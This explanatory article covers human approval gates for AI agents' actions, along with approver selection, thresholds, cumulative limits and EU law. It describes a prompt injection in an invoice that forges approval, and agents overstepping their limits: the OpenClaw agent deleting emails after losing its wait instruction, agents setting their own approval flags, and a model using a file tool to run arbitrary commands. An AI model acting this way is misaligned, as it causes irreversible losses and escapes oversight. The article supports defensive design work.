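# Human approval before an AI system's output is released: who may give it, and how to keep the approval signal out of the model's control

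## What a release approval is and why a software flag can fail

Human approval before release limits what an AI system can do alone. The system prepares an output, such as a bank transfer, an email, a command that deletes files or an answer to a dangerous question, and an approval gate holds it until the approver, someone entitled to release it, approves it. The approval signal is whatever the gate accepts as proof that the approver said yes. Most problems arise because the gate responds only to the signal, so it also opens if anything other than the approver can produce that signal.

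Chatbots that only write text seldom needed an approval gate, because a person read each answer before acting on it. Agents can act before anyone reads their output. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". In practice, an agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, payments or a command line.

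The idea of putting a person between a powerful AI and the world predates AI agents. In one early proposal, builders confine an AI called an "oracle" so that it can only answer questions, and they appoint a human gatekeeper to decide which answers to release. The usual objection is that the gatekeeper has to read an answer to judge it, and a capable enough system might use that answer to persuade or mislead them. A payment is easier to judge than an answer because a person can check its payee and amount against a record.

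### From invoice to payment

Suppose a firm that makes office furniture has an agent that can read the accounts mailbox, look up purchase orders and use the bank's payment service. A clerk asks it to deal with the week's invoices, including one for €18,400 from a timber merchant. The agent finds the matching order and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to perform one action. This call requests a payment and has named arguments for the payee, account number, amount and reference.

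No money has moved when the model writes the tool call, because a model produces only text. The separate program that runs the agent has to extract the call from that text and carry it out. The gate sits between the model's writing the call and the program's carrying it out. The firm's policy is to hold payments above €5,000 for approval, so the program stores the call and notifies the finance manager, who compares the invoice with the order and approves the payment. When the approval signal reaches the gate, the program sends the stored call to the bank. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that permission should be decided for each action at the moment of the tool call, because a broad permission granted when the agent starts up covers too much.

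Now suppose that a fraudster sent the invoice, and that the PDF includes a line in pale gray type saying that the account number has changed, finance has already approved, and the invoice must be paid today. This is a prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It can work because the clerk's request and the fraudster's line reach the model in the same form. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, list this mixing of instructions and data among the features that agents cannot avoid. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as borrowed authority, meaning that a document with no standing in the firm has the effect of an order from someone with the authority to give one. The bank can authenticate the request, which means confirming that it came with the firm's valid credentials. The firm depends on its gate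 for authorization, which means establishing that someone entitled to spend its money wanted this payment.

### A rule in the agent's instructions

The simplest approval gate is a written instruction to the agent. The finance manager tells it not to pay anything above €5,000 until she confirms, and no other mechanism stops the payment. Michael and Roesner, who surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, class such arrangements as having no known enforcement, because they rely on the agent's best effort. Anyone whose words reach the agent, including the fraudster, can supply the "confirmation". The agent can also misread a message as a yes, and the instruction itself can be lost.

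In February 2026, an AI agent apparently lost an instruction to wait for approval from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software then replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, as most agent software does when the window fills. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Windows Central reports that hundreds were lost, while the AI Incident Database's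 *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly "attempted to delete" them. Yue's post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed's Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

Yue made this diagnosis herself and said she might have missed something else in the agent's settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, an inbox to review and the same kind of order to wait. They let the session grow to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that authorized nothing. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterward. The order survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of the 30 sessions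 with deletions were among the 75 whose summaries had lost it. When the researchers repeated the order right after compaction, 13 sessions still ended in deletions. One likely reason is that the agent was still working from the same summary. In the session printed in the paper, the summary described a request for suggestions as a task of deleting emails.

That model is well behind the best, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same kind of loss in stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On a programming task with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.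 Their explanation is that an agent can re-read its files to recover the state of its work, whereas a rule typed into the conversation exists nowhere else, and this would also apply to "Wait for my approval".

Better software can fix much of the forgetting. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks that tempted them to break a stated policy. No model broke the policy while it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. A smaller test compared different places to put the policy. Compaction did not increase violations when the policy was in the system message, the block of standing instructions that such software keeps whole. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when a user had typed the policy into the conversation, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. The last figure matters for Yue's case because OpenClaw, after apologizing, tried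 to fix the problem by writing a new hard rule into its memory.

An explicit rule that stays in view does rather well in tests, but users leave most limits unwritten. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how agents handle these unwritten limits. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and one or more specific actions that the instruction did not cover. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the instruction does not cover posting there from the user's account. The test environment left the unauthorized action technically possible,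 kept a permitted route to the goal open, and included a simulated user who answered only if the agent asked and who refused anything out of bounds.

Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination and 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious text (17.6%). One ordinary pressure was a shortcut with fewer steps than the proper procedure. The malicious text included forged approvals.

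Zhang and colleagues describe the headline figure as one delegated task in five. That seems too strong as a forecast for everyday work, since every task came from a published failure or a variation on one and contained some pressure to overstep. The runs were also short, at most about five minutes, which probably understates trouble of the kind Yue had. The figure does support the narrower claim that an agent's own sense of what it may do is a poor substitute for a gate. Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask, but they asked in fewer than a third of runs. The simulated user, unlike a real one, never tired of answering, and the researchers do not treat the link as proof that asking reduced overstepping.

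### A software flag

The furniture firm can move the rule out of the agent's instructions and into the program that runs the agent. The program stores each payment with the value approved = false. When the finance manager clicks a button, the value becomes true, and the code that connects to the bank checks it before sending anything. This software flag is an improvement because ordinary code does not lose the rule when text is summarized, and a line of gray type in a PDF cannot persuade it to skip the check. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in mid-2026 stopped at least some of the time to ask the user for a decision, though all five are closed-source and the researchers could not see how they handle permissions internally.

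A flag does not record who set it, so a "true" from the finance manager's click is identical to one from anywhere else. A database administrator can set it, and so can a colleague at the manager's unlocked computer or a faulty update that makes "true" the default. The agent can set it too, if it has a command line on the same machine or a tool for editing invoice records. Even without hostile intent, an agent told to clear a backlog may find that a status field is blocking a payment and correct the field as it would a misspelled address. This is the shortcut problem from the study by Zhang and colleagues, and here the obstacle is the approval gate itself.

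Not giving the agent a tool that sets the flag helps, but it is enough only if the agent's other tools do nothing beyond what their designers intended. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on approval gates that an agent cannot get around, describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a tool meant only for editing files to write into the input of a command line, which let it run any command. Another common repair replaces the click with a one-time passcode that the service emails to the account's owner, but the furniture firm's agent is there to read email. In the paper's tests, planted text led agents built on several current models to fetch such a code and use it, although the Claude models tested resisted every attempt.

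A stored value can still be useful. If the flag sits on a separate server, under an account for which the agent has no credentials and no way to get them, the agent cannot set it, leaving only the older problem of careless or dishonest staff. But the firm has to know that this separation holds, which is hard to establish when the agent has broad access.

### A signal from a device the agent cannot operate

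In the third kind of approval, the proof comes from outside the agent's reach. The finance manager has a trusted device, such as her phone or a hardware wallet (a small device that stores secret keys). It displays the payee, the account number and the amount. When she presses a button or gives a fingerprint, the device uses a key that never leaves it to compute a digital signature, which the payment server can verify. The agent can request a signature but cannot make one. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no gate can guarantee that a human approved if the person and the service are connected only through a computer the agent controls, without a trusted element of this kind.

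Other people could still produce the signal: a thief who has the phone and its code, an assistant to whom the manager has lent it, or someone who has registered a second device in her name. The manager must also trust the device's maker. The agent is excluded only if we assume that it cannot press buttons in the physical world. Breckenridge and colleagues state this assumption and concede that a determined user could build a machine to do the pressing. A valid signature also shows only that somebody pressed the button. If the manager approves the fraudster's account number without looking at it, the €18,400 is lost even though the device worked correctly.

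### Two meanings of override

People use "override" for two opposite acts. An override to release is a human decision to let out something the system has blocked or held. For example, the firm's software blocks the timber payment because the account number differs from the one on file, and the manager phones the merchant, learns that the change is genuine and sends the payment. An override to stop is a human decision to halt, reject or reverse something the system would otherwise do, as when the clerk notices the odd account number and cancels the payment before the bank has sent it.

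Release and stop signals need different designs because their errors do different amounts of harm. A mistaken stop delays a payment by a day, while a mistaken or forged release may lose the money permanently. Few people should therefore be able to release a payment, using a signal that is hard to fake, but many should be able to stop one easily. Yue's setup also failed at stopping. According to Tom's Hardware, she twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but could not halt it from her phone. Her orders reached the agent as text, just like the instruction it had already lost. She finally stopped it by running to the Mac mini that hosted it and killing its processes there, which worked without the agent having to follow any instruction.

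## Choosing which outputs must wait for a person

The furniture firm's manager has time to judge only some of the agent's actions, so the gate needs rules for choosing which ones to send for review. Usually, the gate first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of actions that are harmless or easy to undo, and sends the rest to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) presents this sequence as a way to avoid sending so many requests that people approve them by reflex, or so few that the agent can do permanent damage.

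The order in which the gate checks its rules matters because one action can match two of them. Suppose a firm lets its agent delete files in a working folder but forbids it to delete anything the auditors will need. If an audit file is saved in the working folder by mistake, deleting it matches both rules, and the gate will block the deletion only if it checks the forbidden list first.

Designers differ on how to handle an action that no rule mentions. Huang and Zhou send it to a person. The sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defaults to "deny" and permits an action only when there is a reason to. Refusal seems the better default for a kind of action nobody has considered, such as the first use of a newly installed tool, because someone then has to write a rule for it. Asking a person suits a familiar action with unusual details, because the approver at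 least knows how to judge it.

### What the gate looks at

The *Data Governance* policy sorts actions mainly by whether they can be reversed. When the instruction comes from the person the agent works for, reads and drafts need no review at any value, and updates need none below a threshold. Orders, payments and deletions always wait for review because they are irreversible.

Whether an action is reversible depends on its details as well as its type. A user can restore an email for 30 days after an agent moves it to a trash folder, but not after the agent empties the trash. Reading a payroll file leaves the file unchanged, but the agent can then repeat the salaries in an email.

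Approval should be stricter when the possible harm is greater. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to let read-only operations proceed and to require one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers. An amount of money is easy to compare with a threshold. For harms without a price, such as suspending a customer's account, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a severity scale that each institution defines for itself, so that one threshold can cover both financial and non-financial harms.

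A new recipient is a warning sign even when the amount is small. The fraudulent timber invoice for €18,400 exceeds the firm's €5,000 threshold, but a more careful fraudster would have asked for €4,900. The gate can still catch that payment by comparing its account number with the one in the supplier file. This works only if the agent cannot edit the file, since otherwise it could add the new account there.

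The gate can also check where an instruction came from. If it came from content the agent retrieved, the *Data Governance* policy forbids irreversible actions and requires review even for reads, because someone may have planted the text. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the furniture firm's agent from doing its job, since it reads strangers' invoices all day and every payment depends on one. A workable version treats the clerk's request as the instruction and has the gate check any details the agent copied from the invoice against the purchase order and the supplier file.

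### A report that people acted on

Letting every draft through assumes that someone will judge the text before anyone acts on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a mistaken report that nearly caused a military confrontation in spring 2026. The report, which circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

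Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article in which two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Officials did not look closely at the report until just before the operation, when they discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the answer look like ordinary intelligence. The story rests on anonymous sources, CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's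 questions.

Having the analyst in the loop did not prevent the error. An approval gate could have held the report until someone had checked the claim about the cargo against the underlying intelligence. Whether a document must wait for approval should therefore depend on who will act on it. A draft that goes back to the person who requested it can usually be released without approval, but a report that others will use to launch an operation should require approval, as a payment does.

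### Rules that planted text cannot persuade

An attacker who can influence which outputs need approval doesn't have to deceive the approver. If a model reads the invoice and decides whether the payment is risky, the attacker can use the gray line in the PDF to tell it that the payment is routine. AWS therefore advises against relying on a model that has seen the untrusted content behind the request. Fixed rules should make the decision. They can take a model's assessment as an input, but should check it again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes relying on a model to guard the agent as a circular dependency, since the text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the model guarding it.

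A model can safely be allowed to change a fixed rule's decision from "allow" to "ask", but never from "ask" to "allow". An attacker who fools the model can then get through only actions that the fixed rules already allowed.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Uchibeke's company makes the rule checker that could block the agent's transfers. Under permissive rules, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest rules, none of 879 did, but those rules gave the agent no permitted actions and a transfer limit of $0, so any working check would have had the same result. Better evidence comes from several sessions in which participants convinced the model, but the checker still refused the transfer because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list of allowed recipients.

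Models also make sorting errors when nobody is attacking them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used the names and descriptions of tools to label them by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. Yan then simulated rules that forbade each kind of action. Because of wrong labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones is probably lower. A firm with a few dozen tools can avoid this problem by having a person label each one at installation.

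### What a person has time to read

Suppose the firm's agent now proposes 1,000 actions a day, the manager needs 90 seconds to read each one properly, and ten of the actions are wrong. Four of the wrong ones are among the 20 largest or most unusual actions, four are among the next 80, which make payments, delete things or send messages to outsiders, and two are among the remaining 900, which look routine. These numbers are invented.

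| Actions sent to the manager | Reading time per day | Wrong actions she sees | Wrong actions released unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 hours | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 4 | 6 |

Sending every action to a person is probably less safe than it looks in the table. The reviews would take 25 hours, which is more than three people can work in a normal day. A manager who sets aside one hour has 3.6 seconds per action. She would see all ten errors but probably approve most of them, because attention falls as requests multiply.

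With 100 actions in the queue, the firm misses the two errors that look routine, perhaps a wrong price in the internal catalog and an unnecessary look at the payroll. With 20 in the queue, it also misses four medium-sized errors, such as a €900 payment to the wrong supplier or an email that sends one customer another customer's quote.

Reading the extra 80 actions takes two hours and finds four errors, or one every half hour. That time is well spent if a typical error loses the firm €900. Reading the remaining 900 actions would take another 22.5 hours and find two errors, or one every 11 hours or so. A firm can use this comparison to set its thresholds if it has some idea of where the errors are.

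Reading a random sample of the actions the gate released can expose a bad rule, but only slowly. Checking five of the 900 routine actions each day takes seven and a half minutes. If two of the 900 are errors, the sample would find one about every 90 working days, so it does little to prevent a particular loss.

### Approving an action, a plan or a standing rule

A manager who approves each action separately sees the actual payee and amount but is interrupted often. Wang, Li and Tian note that a short coding request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules.

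Approving a whole plan replaces many decisions with one. The manager might approve a plan to match the week's invoices to orders and pay those that agree. But the agent wrote that plan before it opened the invoices, so the plan doesn't include the fraudster's account number. Agents also change their plans as they learn more, which is why Wang, Li and Tian reject any permission fixed in advance as a complete solution. Reviewing a plan can catch a misunderstanding, such as when the manager wanted only a list of unpaid invoices, provided the manager is willing to say no. Each irreversible step still needs its own check.

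A standing rule, such as "always allow payments under €500 to this supplier", saves the manager from reading each request it covers. But Wang, Li and Tian observe that clicks on "always allow" keep widening an agent's permissions and that nothing narrows them again. They trace the July 2025 deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and keeping it revocable. For riskier operations, it recommends either not allowing standing approvals or asking for confirmation again at set intervals.

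Standing rules also need to decide something, but most of the rules in an August 2026 experiment by Yan decided nothing. The 113 participants, US residents who worked outside the software industry, each supervised the same simulated day. An assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the user's stated goals, and seven overstepped them, for example by reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

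Yan compared three arrangements. One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven oversteps. The remaining 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

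The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group with the model. Of the 148 oversteps that went through under the written rules, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every overstep without blocking anything useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

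When the assistant asked about an overstep, the rule writers approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Selection could explain part of this gap, since people who wrote "never" received no requests and are not counted in the 67%. Selection cannot explain the lower overall protection, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's data do not show the cause.

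Some of the oversteps were mild. When the assistant asked 31 rule writers about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, all of them said yes, as many real users would. Without that item the approval rates are 61%, 32% and 40%, so the pattern remains. The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the difference from the model-sorted group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

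In the model-sorted group, every overstep reached a person, yet people still approved nearly half of them. Those who judged all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each. An "ask" rule therefore protects less than a "never" rule, and a firm should not use it for actions it already knows it would refuse. Yan suggests replacing broad "ask" rules with narrower ones that the system proposes from experience. After several approved messages to one recipient, for example, it could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

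### Small actions that add up

People can evade a threshold for single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. The fraudster who wants €18,400 can send four invoices for €4,600, each below the firm's €5,000 limit. If the gate checks only the amount of each invoice, it will release all four without human approval. Uchibeke calls this "structuring" and concedes that the rule checker in the contest would miss it because it judged each call separately.

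Actions that are each allowed can together break a rule, even without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that buys office supplies three times in a day for $90 each. Every purchase complies with the rules, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

A cumulative limit addresses this by having the gate check a running total as well as each single amount. Suppose the firm limits unapproved payments to €5,000 per supplier in any 30 days. A first payment of €4,600 goes out. A second would bring the total to €9,200, so the gate holds it for the manager. The firm can still lose the first payment, so the limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. A rolling 30-day window works better than a calendar month, because with a calendar month an agent could pay €4,600 on the last evening of one month and the same again the next morning.

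The firm also needs a total for all new payees combined, because a fraudster with four bank accounts can pose as four suppliers. If it uses several agents, it needs a total for the whole firm. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents may each place supplier orders of up to $50,000, while the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. One price alert prompts them all to buy at once. Each order passes its own check, but together the orders exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. A single ledger shared by all fifty agents prevents this by refusing any order that would exceed the limit.

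Payments that arrive at the same moment can also exceed the allowance together. If €5,000 remains, two payments of €3,000 may each pass a check against the same €5,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the total and reserving the money in one step, with no other request in between. It does the same for payments that a reviewer has approved, and it keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals.

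Cumulative limits also work for actions other than spending. Each email that Summer Yue's agent deleted was a small loss, so no threshold for single deletions would have caught the problem. A limit of twenty deletions an hour, enforced by a program outside the agent, would have stopped it before it deleted hundreds of emails.

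## Deciding who may approve

When the gate holds the €18,400 timber payment, several people at the furniture firm could decide whether to release it. A suitable approver is competent to judge the output, has the authority to refuse it, is independent of whoever asked for it, and has some information from a source other than the agent. The clerk is not independent, because the agent is acting on the clerk's request. The buyer who ordered the timber can tell whether it arrived but not whether the account number is right. The owner hasn't read a purchase order in years and may not be able to judge the payment. The finance manager is the best choice, provided she checks the supplier file herself.

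### What an approver needs

An approver's competence is hardest to ensure when the agent is better at the work than the approver. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organizations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the operator can judge only whether the system's decisions are acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, repeats her argument in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight.

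For a payment, judging acceptability is enough, because the manager needs to know only that the firm owes this sum to this merchant at this account. Judging acceptability is not enough when the output might contain a flaw that is hard to find, as a long program or a chemical procedure might. If nobody in an organization could find such a flaw, the gate should refuse the output, because an approval would put someone's name on record without adding any protection. Approvers can also lose skills they seldom use. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends periodically testing operators on decisions they make without the system's help, and rotating them across tasks so that they don't act from habit.

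People with formal authority to override a system may be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a classification, but EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The checklist recommends writing the power to override into the job description and letting operators halt a whole system without risk of reprisal.

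Incentives can keep even a competent approver with authority from reviewing outputs properly. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared income records and generated debt notices for welfare recipients. Staff had the power and knowledge to override notices, but many processed them without proper review because, according to the EDPS, management put volume ahead of accuracy. The furniture firm would create the same incentive if it judged its finance manager by how quickly she cleared the queue.

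An old rule in accounting is that the person who orders a payment does not also release it. An agent can hide a breach of that rule because the tool call carries the agent's name instead of the requester's. The gate should therefore record who gave the agent the task and refuse that person's approval. People who supervise their own agents, as Summer Yue did with her inbox, cannot meet this condition. Their approval shows that the agent is doing what they want, which is enough for their own email but doesn't show that a payment from an employer's account is proper.

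The approver also needs evidence that the agent did not write. The agent's summary of the timber invoice would repeat the fraudster's account number. People rely on a machine's answer even when they have the evidence in front of them. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Explanations can make this worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It therefore seems wise for the manager to look up the account number before she reads the agent's reasons for the payment, though neither study tested that order.

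### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list would cover an agent that screens a furniture firm's job applicants, but probably not one that pays the firm's invoices.

Article 14 covers how the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, must design it. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to this task to:

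- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two powers are overrides to stop. None of the five requires an output to wait until a person approves it.

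Article 14(5) does impose such a wait for remote biometric identification, which is recognizing people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer, the organization using the system, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are the most obvious users of the technology, so the exception could remove the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest.

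Article 26(2) requires deployers of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Neither article mentions independence from the requester, so a deployer could arguably comply while letting a well-trained manager approve her own request.

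As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts begin on August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

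Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

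An organization cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who signs whatever the system produces. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has consistently held that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The commentary adds that this person also needs independence, time and information. A bank employee who sees each rejected loan application but is not allowed to reverse a rejection would fail the Board's test.

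### Requiring more than one approver

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person, and gives the withdrawal of funds as an example. How much a second reviewer adds depends on how much each one catches. Suppose each catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, a rate from the research on approval fatigue, and the gate releases a request only if both approve. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, the first reviewer stops 136. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the second stops 13.6% of the remaining 864, or about 118 more. Together they stop about 25%:

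1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.254

It would take five such reviewers to stop just over half.

The pair does worse if both miss the same requests. If the first reviewer would have stopped 77 of the second's 136 catches anyway, the second adds only 59, and the pair stops 19.5%. If their catches overlap completely, the pair stops 13.6%, the same as one reviewer alone.

In k-of-n approval, the gate releases a request when any k of the n people entitled to approve it do so. The table compares several such rules, assuming that everyone reviews every request and that their mistakes are unrelated. The 80% rate of catching bad requests and the 5% rate of wrongly refusing good ones are invented.

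| Rule for release | Dangerous requests stopped if each reviewer catches 13.6% | Dangerous requests stopped if each catches 80% | Good requests held if each wrongly refuses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 13.6% | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two approves | 1.8% | 64% | 0.25% |
| Both of two approve | 25.4% | 96% | 9.8% |
| Two of three approve | 5.0% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three approve | 35.5% | 99.2% | 14.3% |

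Two-of-three approval is worse than a single reviewer when reviewers are careless, because two careless approvals outvote one correct refusal. When reviewers are careful, it is a good compromise that stops nearly 90% of dangerous requests and holds up very few good ones. A firm that doesn't know how careful its reviewers are should not assume that a majority vote adds safety.

A k-of-n rule also helps in ways that do not depend on how carefully approvers read. If the gate needs two approvals, a thief with one approver's device cannot release anything. If any two of three approvers can give them, the firm can still pay its suppliers when one approver is ill or has lost a phone. Requiring two approvals but letting any single refusal hold the request keeps both benefits and avoids the majority problem.

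That arrangement gives everyone a veto. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents do to cloud systems, uses a more selective rule. The gate rejects a request if anyone with a veto rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a set threshold. It approves the request if neither has happened and there are at least k approvals. Otherwise, it escalates the request to someone else to settle.

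Suppose the firm requires approval from any two of the finance manager, the buyer and the owner, rejects a request after two refusals, and gives the finance manager a veto over changed bank details. If she refuses the timber payment, it stops, whatever the others decide. If she approves, the buyer refuses and the owner doesn't answer, neither threshold is met, so the gate escalates the request. EDPS recommends writing down in advance who breaks such a tie.

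Veto power suits someone who can recognize a danger that the others would miss. A veto made in error, like any other mistaken stop, usually causes only a delay.

He and Yu's prototype has seven evaluators, only one of which involves a person. The others are software that checks, for example, the written policy or which systems depend on the one about to change. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, so software alone could meet this requirement. A gate meant to guarantee human approval should therefore require that approval separately. He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, which can show that the rule runs as designed but not how well human reviewers would judge.

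### What makes reviewers independent

Two reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes if both read the agent's summary, if the second can see that the first has approved, or if both answer to a boss who wants the payment made. The gate can keep the second reviewer from seeing the first's approval by sending both requests at once and hiding each answer until both are in. Avoiding the other two problems depends on where the reviewers get their information and whom they work for.

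Choosing people with different jobs helps, but less than it seems to, because each detail may still be checked by only one of them. He and Yu argue for evaluators that differ in kind, because a policy check can overlook outdated information and a person can overlook a malformed field. At the furniture firm, the buyer could confirm that the timber arrived and the finance manager could check the account number. Together they would catch more kinds of error, but a fraudster who had changed only the account number would need to fool only one person. The firm could instead have two reviewers check the account number, one by comparing it with the supplier file and the other by calling the merchant on a phone number the firm already had.

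Colleagues also share an employer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. As EDPS summarizes the results, the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same company would probably share that tendency. When the likely victim is outside the company, such as a rejected applicant, an outside reviewer would be a better check.

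The EDPS suggests recording how often reviewers agree. If two reviewers have agreed on a thousand requests in a row, the second may be copying the first, or neither may be reading the requests. The requests may also all have been good, so the firm would have to investigate before blaming anyone.

### Enrolling approvers and delegating authority

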